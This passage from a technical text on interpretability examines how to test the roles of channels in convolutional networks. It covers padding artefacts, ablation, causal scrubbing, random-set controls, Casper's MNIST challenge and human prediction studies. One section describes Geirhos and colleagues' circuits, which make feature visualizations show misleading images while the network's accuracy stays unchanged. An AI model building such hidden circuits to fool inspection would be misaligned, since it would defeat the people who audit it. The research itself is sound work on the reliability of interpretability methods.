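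This result does not depend on the ReLU. It holds for any unit whose output stays the same when h and v exchange values, such as one that outputs the smaller or the larger of the two. In white noise, h and v are independent and have the same distribution, so both filters must contribute equally to such a unit's average. The average must then be a multiple of w_h + w_v, or blank.

The response-weighted covariance does separate the units. The "both" unit's output depends only on h + v, so weighting the noise by its response changes the variance in only one direction. The "either" unit also responds when one filter's output is large and the other's is negative, which increases the variance along the difference between the filters. The table gives the weighted variances for s = 1 and t = 1.

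| Direction | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|
| w_h + w_v | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| w_h − w_v | 1 | 1.5 |
| Any direction perpendicular to these | 1 | 1 |

Drawn shapes separate edge, corner and surround channels with far less data. The next table gives the channels' outputs at the ink pixel on the border of each shape, for bars three pixels wide.

| Drawn shape | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of a vertical bar | 0 | 1 |
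| Top side of a horizontal bar | 0 | 1 |
| Top left corner of a bar | 1 | 2 |
| Top right corner of a bar | 0 | 1 |
| Top left corner at half contrast | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal edge, ink to the lower right | 1 | 2 |

A single bar distinguishes the units but doesn't show that the "both" unit detects corners. That unit responds as strongly to a diagonal edge as to a corner, because h + v is a linear filter for diagonal edges. It also misses faint corners. A test for a corner channel should therefore include straight edges at many orientations and corners at several contrasts.

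Cadena and colleagues describe a more tolerant design that adds the outputs of two model complex cells, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge, positioned to detect a top left corner together. Each edge can shift slightly without weakening the response. The response-weighted average of this unit would be blank, as it is for a single complex cell.

Such a unit also responds strongly to the average of two images that each activate it strongly. Cadena and colleagues tested for this property in VGG-19 by averaging pairs of optimised images. Units tuned to a shape kept most of their response, while the response of texture units dropped substantially, because averaging spoils a texture.

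### Four reasons for activity around an object

At least four causes other than a surround channel can make a feature map bright around a digit and dark on the digit itself.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bias | Constant images | The channel responds to an empty page |
| Centre-surround filter | Background brighter than the object | A thin ring moves from just outside the outline to just inside |
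| Halo along the outline | Larger object, then a shifted one | A band of fixed width follows the outline on both sides |
| Padding artefact | Different padding | The response at the image border changes or disappears |

In a constant image, every pixel has the same value g. Away from the border, a first-layer channel with bias b and weights w outputs b + g · Σw before the ReLU, so two constant images are enough to find the bias and the sum of the weights. The background channel outputs 1 for g = 0 and 0.5 for g = 0.5, so its bias is 1 and its weights sum to −1. Deeper channels also have constant outputs away from the border, and no response there can depend on an object.

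Some units in trained networks respond to nearly everything. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video. One group of units in its convolutional layers was strongly active throughout every stimulus, regardless of pattern or direction. An experimenter who tried only one stimulus could mistake such a unit for a detector of some feature in that stimulus.

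A simple centre-surround filter has a weight of −1 in the middle and 1/8 on each of the eight neighbours. It outputs zero on every constant image. Next to a long vertical edge, it outputs 3/8 on the nearest paper pixel and zero one pixel further out, so its output forms a thin ring around the object. If we swap the brightness of ink and paper, the ring moves to the outermost pixels of the object. A surround channel would still respond outside the object.

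A halo can arise when pooling follows an outline detector. Suppose we take the absolute-difference channel and keep the largest output within two columns on either side. For a bar in columns 13 to 15, the result is 1 from columns 10 to 18, which covers the bar and some of its surroundings. For a block in columns 8 to 20, the response splits into two bands, in columns 5 to 10 and 18 to 23, and is zero in the middle of the block and on the rest of the page. This gap between the bands doesn't appear with thin strokes, so the test object should be wider than the halo.

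Centre-surround filters are especially likely in networks with depthwise convolution, where each filter takes input from only one channel of the previous layer. Each kernel can therefore be viewed as a single small image, even deep in the network. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million depthwise kernels of each of two sizes from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained another network to describe each kernel by a single number and found ten recurring shapes. These include a bright centre with a dark rim, its negative, cross-shaped versions of both, and edge-like and line-like patterns, but no corners. The ten shapes accounted for 97% of the kernels in one version of ConvNeXtV2, but only 57% in ConvMixer.

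A deep kernel's shape is not enough to identify its channel's role, because the kernel is applied to a feature map, not the image. For example, an edge-shaped kernel applied to a fur channel would mark the border of a furry region. Babaiee and colleagues subtracted each kernel's mean before sorting. This turns a uniform kernel, such as the background channel's, into all zeros, and removes the difference between a centre-surround kernel that responds to a blank page and one that does not. The channels' responses to constant images would show that difference.

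### Responses to the image border

Padding can make a channel respond on a blank page even if its own bias is zero. Suppose the first layer contains the background channel, which outputs 1 everywhere on a blank page. The second layer pads this map with zeros before applying its filters. An edge filter [-1, 0, 1] in the second layer then outputs 1 − 0 = 1 down the left column and, after the ReLU, 0 everywhere else. Each further 3 by 3 layer can carry the effect one pixel inwards, so within a few layers it can cross the four-pixel margin around an MNIST digit.

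In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a traffic-light detector. They fed it an image of zeros and averaged each layer's feature maps. The first layer's average was constant, but the second's had a frame one pixel wide, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. In later layers the frame thickened into several lines and spread inwards.

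These lines affected the detector's scores. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when the light fell in one of the affected bands, but a high score when the researchers shifted the scene up or down. Replacing the zeros with mirror padding, which copies pixels from just inside the border, removed most of the lines. After retraining, the detector's average precision rose from 49.58% to 57%.

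Padding can also make learned kernels lopsided, and a lopsided kernel could easily be mistaken for an edge filter. When a ResNet halves the size of a feature map from a 224 by 224 image, it uses the padding only at the top and left. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average kernel was clearly lopsided in some of these layers. The asymmetry largely disappeared when they retrained the networks on 225 by 225 images, for which the networks use the padding evenly.

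In a later paper, *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking for artefacts with constant images, random images and a single object on a constant background. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, a single object produced nine separate patches of activity. Their spacing matched that of the weights in one layer, whose filters skip pixels. Such patches beside an object could look like a response to its surroundings, but padding does not cause them.

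Information about the border can spread across the whole feature map. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) kept the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 fixed and trained one small layer to predict horizontal position from their feature maps. On plain white images, the predictions correlated with the true position at 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. When the small layer received the white images directly, the correlation was zero.

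Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. A larger study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that zero padding causes networks to encode position and that networks without padding cannot do so. A channel in a padded network may therefore respond in the margin because of the margin's position rather than a nearby object.

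*Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) estimates how many channels specialise in the border by comparing each channel's outputs there with its most extreme outputs elsewhere. An ordinary edge channel also responds to the border, but no more strongly than to strong edges inside the picture. About 2% of the filters in three ImageNet networks met the criterion for border specialisation, and roughly three quarters of these responded to only one side of the image.

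In the examples that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues examined closely, the special response disappeared when they replaced the zero padding with reflected pixels. One channel responded along the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 filter does not reach the padding, so it must have received information about the border from an earlier layer. Looking only at the outermost row would have missed the cause.

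Networks that generate images also pick up position from the border. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) describes position information that starts at the borders of feature maps and weakens towards the centre.

Keeping the probe away from the border reduces the problem of padding artefacts. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared padding methods in networks that sharpen enlarged images and found that the differences in error between methods levelled out when the outputs were cropped to the centre. For a digit network, we can put the digit on a much larger blank background, since convolutional layers work on images of any size. A padding artefact then moves outwards with the border, while a response to the digit's surroundings stays next to the digit.

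## Testing a proposed role by changing the network

A channel can respond to every corner and ignore every straight edge, and still have no effect on the network's answer. Suppose the last layer takes the largest value in the edge channel's map, e, and the largest value in the corner channel's map, c, and combines them into a class score:

s = v₁ · e + v₂ · c

If v₂ is 0 after training, the corner channel's output has no effect on the score. An experimenter can discover this by changing that output and observing that the score stays the same, but not by recording the channel's responses, which do not depend on v₂.

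Choosing channels by how strongly they respond can even select the wrong ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examined ViT-B, an image classifier that processes a picture as patches instead of sliding filters over it. In deeper layers, feature activity reflected the picture's class more clearly, but the features that drove the classification were less often the most active ones, and the most active ones came to inhibit it.

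### Ablation, patching and causal scrubbing

Ablation replaces a channel's output with a value that does not depend on the current image. Activation patching replaces it with the channel's output on a different image. Causal scrubbing also swaps outputs between images, but only between images that are equivalent under the proposed explanation.

Suppose we think that a channel detects corners at the top right, and that the network uses it to tell a 7 from a 0. The table gives the prediction for each intervention.

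| Intervention | What we do | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replace the channel's map on a 7 with a fixed value | The score for 7 falls |
| Activation patching | Copy the channel's map from a 7 into the run on a 0 | The score for 7 rises |
| Causal scrubbing | Replace the map on one 7 with the map from another 7 that has the same corner | The answer stays the same |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on some set of inputs, and steering, which adds to a feature's activity, as evidence that the feature is sufficient in some context. Patching a corner into a 0 is close to steering. A channel can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if two channels detect the same corners and the next layer takes the larger of their outputs, removing just one changes nothing, and we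 have to remove both to see that the network uses them.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the idea that an explanation of a network implies which internal values we can swap without changing its behaviour. If the corner is all that matters in the channel's map, we can swap the maps of any two 7s with that corner and the network's answers should stay the same. If the answers change, later layers must be using something else in the map, such as stroke thickness.

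The explanation may still be wrong even if the answers stay the same. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for reverse-engineering networks, warns that causal scrubbing can misidentify correlated features. For example, if every 7 with a sharp corner also has a long top stroke, swapping maps among these 7s preserves both features, so the test cannot show which one the network uses. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) provide a general theory of such explanations, in which a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network's details.

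### What to put in a channel's place

The survey distinguishes zero ablation, which sets a component's output to 0, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the training data. Zero is a natural choice for the edge channel, which outputs 0 wherever there is no edge. The background channel, however, outputs 0 only on solid ink, so zero ablation gives the later layers the values this channel would output for a page completely covered in ink, which resembles no digit. If accuracy collapses, this unusual input may be the cause, even if the later layers normally make little use of the channel.

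Mean ablation is safer here. On a page with a bar 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, the background channel's average output is 0.92. Setting the whole map to 0.92 removes the bar's position without making the whole page look like ink.

Where in the computation we intervene also matters. If we set the background channel's nine weights to 0 but leave its bias at +1, it outputs 1 everywhere, as it would on a blank page. If we set its output to 0 instead, we imitate a page of solid ink. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a similar problem in transformers, whose layers contain several parallel components called attention heads. A natural way to switch off one head in code acts after the layer has mixed the heads' outputs, so it does not isolate that head.

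The same study warns against measuring the effect by accuracy alone. A network that is already guessing can't get worse, and one that is nearly always right can lose much of its confidence without making more errors. If an ablation lowers a logistic classifier's score for the correct class from +3 to +1, its probability falls from 95% to 73%, but the answer is still correct.

According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave the replacement value, the measure and the set of reference images implicit, although the result depends on all three. The paper also reports two problems found in earlier research. In a language model, where an intervention seemed to locate a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. And patching part of a layer's activity can change behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.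 The same could happen when we patch a corner into a 0, because the later layers then receive a combination of channel outputs that no real image produces.

### Comparing with random channels

Removing enough channels will damage any network, so the effect of removing a chosen set has to be compared with that of removing other sets of the same size. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of Birman cats. The study reconstructed an image from each channel's activity and ranked the channels by how spatially concentrated the reconstruction was. It calculated the ranking from one picture, then removed channels in that order for every Birman test picture.

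With 70% of the channels removed, the network's probability for "Birman" was 0.61 if the most concentrated channels were removed first, 0.88 if the least concentrated were removed first, and 0.83 on average over 50 random orders. The most concentrated channels therefore mattered more than typical ones, and a ranking from a single picture held for the rest of the class. But the random sets matched the chosen sets only in the number of channels. If concentrated channels also tend to be more active, part of the difference may come from removing more activity.

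*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) uses an experimental design that would suit surround channels. In one test on networks that remove noise from images, the experimenters set 140 channels that respond to visual illusions to zero and measured how much the illusion signal weakened in a later layer. They repeated this with 500 random sets of 140 channels. If no random set weakens the signal as much as the chosen set, the chance of such a result for a set with no special role is at most 1 in 501.

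In a separate test, the experimenters check whether the channels are "read-only", meaning that they carry information about the illusion but affect the output less than other channels do. They compare the reconstructed image with and without the 140 channels, then do the same for five random sets of channels. A smaller change than for the random sets suggests that the network hardly uses the 140 channels. With only five random sets, however, the chosen set would produce the smallest change one time in six by chance, so a single comparison is weak evidence. For a surround channel, we would similarly test whether later layers receive its information and whether the classification depends on it.

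### A digit network with a hidden rule

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, invented a rule that labeled about half of the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0. He trained a small convolutional network that reached 95.58% test accuracy on these labels, then challenged others to recover the rule from the network. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers too often chose networks and tasks that their methods could already handle, so he wanted a problem that the solvers had not picked.

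Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (StefanHex, 2023) describes the network as two convolutional layers with pooling, followed by a fully connected layer of 200 neurons and two outputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fed it ordinary MNIST images and images optimised to activate particular neurons, but not class averages or noise.

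They concentrated on the 200 neurons. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the neurons' activity across the data, and when they plotted the images along these directions, the points formed a V. Images labelled 0 lay at the corner and images labelled 1 lay along the two arms. The optimised images for individual neurons mostly showed either the shape of a 1 or the same shape with light and dark reversed.

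Casper had supplied a picture of a 1 as a hint, and this picture lay furthest out on one arm of the plot. The picture furthest out on the second arm was a 0, which didn't help the solvers. When they instead fed in the hint with its brightness reversed, it matched the direction of that second arm.

By trial and error, they then found a formula for the labels. Let c be the hint image and x the image to classify, with ink equal to 1. The score is

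q(x) = Σ xₖ · (cₖ − 0.5)

and the label is 0 if q lies between about −68 and −30, and 1 if it is higher or lower. This formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of the images.

Casper's actual rule used the distance D(x) = Σ |xₖ − cₖ|, with label 1 for small and large distances and label 0 for medium ones. The two rules look different but are almost the same. If c contains only pure ink and paper, then |xₖ − cₖ| is xₖ where c has paper and 1 − xₖ where it has ink, so

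D(x) = (total ink in c) − 2 · q(x)

A medium distance therefore corresponds to a medium score. The formulas differ only where both images have a grey pixel. This supports the solvers' guess that most of the disagreements with the network were the network's errors.

The score also explains the 0 on the second arm, because the score is lowest for images with a lot of ink away from the stroke of the 1, such as a bold 0. On real digits, a neuron that responds to a reversed 1 would have nearly the same activity as one that responds to a lot of ink away from that stroke, so the optimised images may have suggested too specific a name for these neurons.

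### Testing the solution

The interventions treated the neurons as three groups: 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect the reversed 1, and 121 that do nothing useful. StefanHex first tried zero ablation, which failed for the same reason it would fail for the background channel. When the reversed-1 neurons detected nothing, their contribution to the score for label 1 was negative. Setting them to zero therefore raised this score, and almost every image received the label 1.

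Replacing each neuron's output with its lowest value in the data avoided the problem. On images similar to the 1, removing the 1 detectors reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the reversed-1 detectors had almost no effect. On images similar to the reversed 1, the opposite happened. General damage to the network could not explain why each group mattered almost only for the images its proposed role predicted.

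The pair then used causal scrubbing to test all three groups at once. They replaced the outputs of the useless neurons with those from a randomly chosen image. For detectors that should be inactive, they used outputs from another image on which those detectors should also be inactive. For detectors that should be active, they used outputs from an image with a similar score q. With all 200 neurons altered, the network gave the same label as before for 93% to 94% of the images, provided that the scores of the swapped images were within about 1% of each other. They estimated that the rule gives the label 1 to about 31,000 of 60,000 images, so a network that always output 1 would match about half of the labels.

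These tests support a claim about groups of neurons. They do not show that each of the 48 neurons detects the whole shape of the 1, because swapping images with similar scores would also work if each neuron detected only part of it. The solvers also noticed that every important neuron pushed towards label 1, and had the impression, which they did not test, that the network treats label 0 as "everything else". They did not assign roles to the convolutional channels, so the case is an example of how to test a role, without evidence about edge, corner or surround channels in this network.

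Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. He found the causal scrubbing the most compelling evidence. He regretted giving the hint because it let one person find the rule by trying inputs, without examining the network's internals. He was still confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

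Casper's second challenge used a small transformer that classified pairs of numbers. The two researchers explained how the network worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. Researchers who probe a network for a rule assume that it has learned one, but this network apparently had not. It seemed to label each point by interpolating between nearby training examples.

Casper conceded that both were toy problems and wanted future ones to be more realistic. A commenter replied that toy problems take fewer resources to work on, isolate one difficulty at a time and suit methods that are not yet mature. Casper answered that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that do not scale had helped make the field unproductive. A toy network is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking a probing method, because someone knows the correct answer.

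### Raising the biases of a layer

An experimenter can also strengthen a channel's output instead of removing it. Neuroscientists do this with microstimulation, in which an electrical current excites a group of neurons. Borji and Lin imitated it in their MNIST network by raising the bias of every channel in one layer:

new b = old b + λ · k · (sum of the channel's outputs) / (its largest output)

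Here k is the strength of the stimulation, and λ is a constant for each layer that allows for differences in sensitivity. The test images were digits mixed with white noise in varying proportions. Without stimulation, the network's recognition accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve as the share of the digit increased, as it does for human observers.

| Layer | Effect of raising the biases |
|---|---|
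| Fully connected layer | Every digit became easier to recognise in noise |
| Second convolutional layer | 3 became easier, 0 and 1 became harder |
| First convolutional layer | Almost every digit became harder |

Lowering the biases of the fully connected layer made every digit harder to recognise. Borji and Lin compare their results with an experiment in which stimulating monkeys' face-selective neurons made them more likely to report a face. But the effect is hardly surprising in the network's fully connected layer, because the formula raises the most active units most, and most of these favour the digit in a layer so close to the output.

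In the first layer, lowering the biases almost always hurt recognition too. Borji and Lin suspect that all digits share the features this layer detects, so any disturbance hurts recognition. Another possible reason is that changing a bias changes the channel's role. With a bias of +0.5, the edge channel outputs 0.5 on blank paper and so no longer marks only edges, while a bias of −0.5 makes it miss faint edges.

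The formula also raises the biases of some channels much more than others. On the page with the 3 by 20 bar, the edge channel outputs 1 at 40 positions, so the fraction in the formula is 40. The background channel responds almost everywhere, and its fraction is 724. Its bias would therefore rise 18 times as much, even if the network made no use of it. This means the experiment can compare layers but can't identify the role of a single channel. To do that, we would raise each channel's bias separately, by the same amount.

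### Untrained networks, other seeds and shuffled labels

Interventions show whether a network uses a channel, but not whether the channel's response results from training. Even a random filter can appear to detect outlines. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has no bias and nine weights drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, and A, B and C are the sums of its left, middle and right columns.

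Before the ReLU, the filter outputs 0 on blank paper. As it moves from the left onto a wide vertical stroke, it outputs C and then B + C. On solid ink it outputs A + B + C, and as it leaves the stroke on the right, it outputs A + B and then A. The channel outlines the stroke if at least one of the four edge sums is positive and A + B + C is negative, since the ReLU then sets the output on solid ink to zero.

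A + B + C is negative half the time. All five sums are negative only if A and C are both negative (probability 1/4) and B is either negative or smaller in size than both A and C (probability 2/3), which gives 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The probability of an outline is therefore 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. An untrained layer with 64 such filters would contain about 21 channels that respond along at least one side of a wide stroke but not in its middle or on blank paper.

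An outline in a feature map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to detect edges. Researchers should also run the same probes on comparison networks, as in this table.

| Comparison network | What stays the same | What it means if similar channels appear |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Architecture | The response does not require training |
| Trained from another random start | Architecture, images and labels | The response is not an accident of one training run |
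| Trained on shuffled labels | Architecture and images | The response does not require learning the real classes |

Laskar and colleagues used the first comparison to show that the second layer's preference for textures almost disappeared with random weights. The comparison works for responses but not for the effect of ablation on accuracy, because an untrained digit network scores only about 10%, and ablation can barely lower that.

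For networks trained from other random starts, or seeds, we first have to match the channels. Swapping two channels, along with the weights that later layers apply to them, does not change the network's output, so there is no reason to expect the fifth channel in one network to resemble the fifth in another. We can pair channels by how similarly they respond to a set of probes, but with 64 candidates the best match may look good by chance. A second set of probes, not used for the pairing, provides a fairer test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* similarly requires its controls to use data that was not used to select the heads.

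We shuffle the labels by assigning them to the training images at random, so the network can only memorise them. If we average 6,000 images with the same shuffled label, the result is almost identical to the average of the whole training set. Even at a pixel with ink in half of all images, the ten averages would typically differ from the overall mean by only about 0.006. Both networks in the comparison should therefore receive class averages calculated from the true labels.

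## Whether roles found with artificial inputs hold for real images

The channels that respond to an average digit or to noise may not be the ones that respond to a real digit. A class average is blurred and low in contrast, and noise contains no objects, so both lie outside the training data. When we infer a channel's role from its response to these inputs, we assume that the network processes them as it processes real images.

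A small example shows how this can mislead. Two first-layer channels each have a single weight of 1 on the centre pixel, with biases of 0 and −0.5. A second-layer channel adds the first output and subtracts twice the second, so before its own ReLU it computes, for a pixel of value x between 0 and 1,

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

The result is 0 on paper, 0 on solid ink and 0.5 on mid-grey. On a real digit, this channel marks only the thin grey rim of each stroke. A class average is grey wherever handwriting varies, so the channel responds across most of the digit. An experimenter who saw only the average would call it a stroke detector. A later layer could even subtract a large multiple of g from another channel, which would switch that channel off on the grey parts of every class average but leave it unaffected on the solid ink of real digits.

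### Different paths through the same network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a switch of this kind into InceptionV1. Their probes were images optimised to activate a chosen unit. They wanted a unit A that responded to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image showed a donut. They started from an existing feather unit F and an existing donut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised images. With a large constant k, the circuit is

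B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. On an optimised image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The classifier was right on 99.49% of new images. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, although every optimised image now showed the wrong thing.

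Geirhos and colleagues' second trick needed no classifier and relied on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units to a ResNet-50 with biases so negative that optimised images activated them but no photograph did. Optimising for any of the 512 units in one layer then gave nearly the same image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

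Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a difference in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made optimised images for units in its last layer, where the correct role of each unit is known because each stands for one class. They then recorded the activity that each image produced in every earlier layer and compared it with the activity produced by photographs, using a rank correlation. Let r(same) be the average correlation between two photographs of one class, r(different) the average for photographs of two classes, and r(optimised) the average between a class's photographs and its optimised image. The score for a layer is

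[r(optimised) − r(different)] / [r(same) − r(different)]

A score of 1 means that a layer's activations for the optimised cat and a photographed cat are as similar as its activations for two photographed cats, and a score of 0 means that they are only as similar as its activations for a photographed cat and a photographed pizza. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

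Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural ones. Their result more securely supports a narrower claim, that the two kinds of image produce different overall patterns of activity in the layers leading to the same unit. A correlation over a whole layer includes every channel, and many channels have no influence on the cat unit. The correlation could therefore be low even if the optimised cat and the photographed cat shared the few channels that matter. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their check as necessary but not sufficient, and note that similar activity in the late layers could still come from different paths.

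They also prove that knowing a unit's best and worst inputs, and its outputs there, does not guarantee any useful prediction for other inputs. For example, the edge channel, max(0, v), and a second channel, 10 · max(0, v − 0.9), both output 1 on an edge of full contrast and 0 on a blank page. On an edge with 80% of full contrast, the first outputs 0.8 and the second 0. The proof concerns the worst case, so typical units may be easier to predict. It also assumes that the experimenter knows only the two extremes, whereas testing a series of drawn edges with different contrasts would distinguish the two channels.

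These experiments did not include class averages or noise. The classifier trick would probably work on them too, since both are easy to distinguish from photographs. The negative-bias trick would not work on class averages in the first layer, because the response to an average is never larger than the mean response to the real images.

Repeating the layer-by-layer check with class averages requires a different upper limit. Suppose the activity for each image of a class is a shared pattern plus independent variation, and two images of the class correlate at 0.25. Each image then correlates with the shared pattern at √0.25, or 0.5. In the first layer before the ReLU, the response to the class average is this shared pattern, so the average could score above 1 despite its blur. A fairer upper limit is the correlation between one image's activity and the mean activity of the other images in its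 class.

Noise doesn't belong to a class, so we can't compare it with real images of the same class. Instead, we can record the range of each channel's outputs on real images and count how many channels leave that range when we feed in noise. Even if every channel stays within its range, the combination of outputs may be one that no real image produces, so this check also can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

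### Bars against photographs, layer by layer

Bars and gratings are more like the drawn shapes and oriented noise of the earlier tests than optimised images are. Fu's master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), tested whether bars and gratings locate the part of the image that a unit uses. A unit's theoretical receptive field follows from the filter sizes, but the unit may depend on only a small part of it. Neuroscientists often look for the area that a neuron responds to by moving a bar around until the neuron fires.

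Fu used 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, orientation and position. For each unit, he kept the bars that produced more than half of its maximum response to any bar, weighted each by the response it produced, and added them up to make a map. For comparison, he found the 100 patches from 50,000 photographs that activated the unit most, and traced which of their pixels affected its output. Covering small parts of the patches with noise gave almost the same maps as tracing, so the comparison maps do not depend on that one method. He left out the first layers, whose receptive fields were too small for the bars.

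In the second layer of AlexNet, the two methods mostly agreed on the centre of the region, and the horizontal positions correlated at 0.81. Agreement fell quickly in deeper layers, and it also fell with depth in VGG16. In ResNet18 it rose and fell from layer to layer, perhaps because the network has connections that skip layers and the receptive fields of its last layers are larger than the image.

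Part of the fall in correlation in AlexNet has a statistical cause. In its deeper layers, nearly all the maps from photographs are centred near the middle of the receptive field, and a correlation is low when one of the two quantities hardly varies. But the maps from bars are often centred well away from the middle, so they do misplace the centres.

The likely cause is that bars activate these units only weakly. In the AlexNet layers that Fu examined, no unit responded more strongly to any bar than to its best photograph. For most units, the best bar produced less than half the average response to the ten best patches. The photographs had an advantage because the 50,000 images contain far more patches than there were bars, but more bars would still lack texture.

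Adding six colours to the bars improved the results for some units. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responds to magenta near the centre of its receptive field. Coloured bars located this region correctly, whereas black and white bars placed it on the right. Coloured bars did not change the overall decline with depth, though, and no unit responded more strongly to a bar than to its best photograph.

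Gratings worked worst. Fu presented 113,280 of them in circular patches, and the maps filled with overlapping circles because he added the whole patch to the map even when the unit responded to only part of it. This flaw comes from the mapping method, so it isn't evidence against using gratings to test orientation or phase.

The thesis is indirect evidence about class averages and noise, but it suggests the same decline with depth, because both lack the combinations of texture, colour and shape that drive the deeper units in photographs. It also gives reason for caution about the surround channel, whose role depends on where it responds. If a deep channel responds only weakly to an artificial object, its feature map may show the response in the wrong place.

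### Can people predict what a channel will do?

A role is meant to predict responses to new images, so we can test a probe by asking people to make such predictions. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for channels throughout InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the first experiment, ten participants saw reference images, either optimised or photographic, that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They were then asked which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

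Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% of the time with photographs, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants showed no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who did not. The task was easier than the one an experimenter faces, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's responses. It also favoured photographs as references, since participants had to match them to other photographs.

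Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder to solve by relying on features that merely occur together. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different 90 by 90 pixel square in each of two copies. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should matter more than covering the ears. The main analysis used 50 online participants for each kind of reference.

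| Reference images | Which photograph activates the channel more? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would score 50% in both tasks. In the second, always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63%, without any knowledge of the channel. Optimised images therefore added little, and had no measurable advantage over photographs in the task designed to reveal one. The two lead researchers took the test too and did only slightly better than the online participants. However, a square of fixed size can cover several features or only part of one, which limits how well even someone who had correctly identified the channel's role could do.

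*Capability ≠ Interpretability* has since exposed a flaw in the first task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that participants could find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, a participant can reject the new photograph of corn without knowing what the channel detects. As a control, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about its role. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the patch-based ViT-B/32.

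The two baselines differ, so the flaw can reverse a comparison. An earlier study scored the ResNet at 83% and the ViT at 80%, but the ResNet is 23 points above its baseline and the ViT is about 26 points above its own.

The flaw does not account for the advantage of photographs. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so participants could not answer by elimination. Participants were right 65% of the time with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. The task with covered squares also used only strongly activating reference images.

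Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two open-ended tasks. Participants saw an optimised image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps showing where it responded in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six ViT networks. Clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 out of 100, where 50 means a click on a spot of average activity.

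Random clicking would average 50 only if half the image had below-average activity. If that share is q, clicks at random positions score 75 − 50q on average. For a feature that responds in one small spot, q might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 35. Features with concentrated activity are therefore harder to score well on by luck, which makes it more notable that networks with such features did better in the study.

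The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. Borji and Lin's digit-like noise averages were misleading in the same way.

These experiments used optimised images and photographs, so they don't show how well people would do with class averages or noise. Both tasks would be easy to adapt. We could show participants a channel's responses to the ten average digits and to noise, then ask them to click where the channel will respond most in an image of a new handwritten digit. A participant who has identified the background channel correctly should click on blank paper, while one who has mistaken it for an outline detector should click beside a stroke.

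### Channels with several roles

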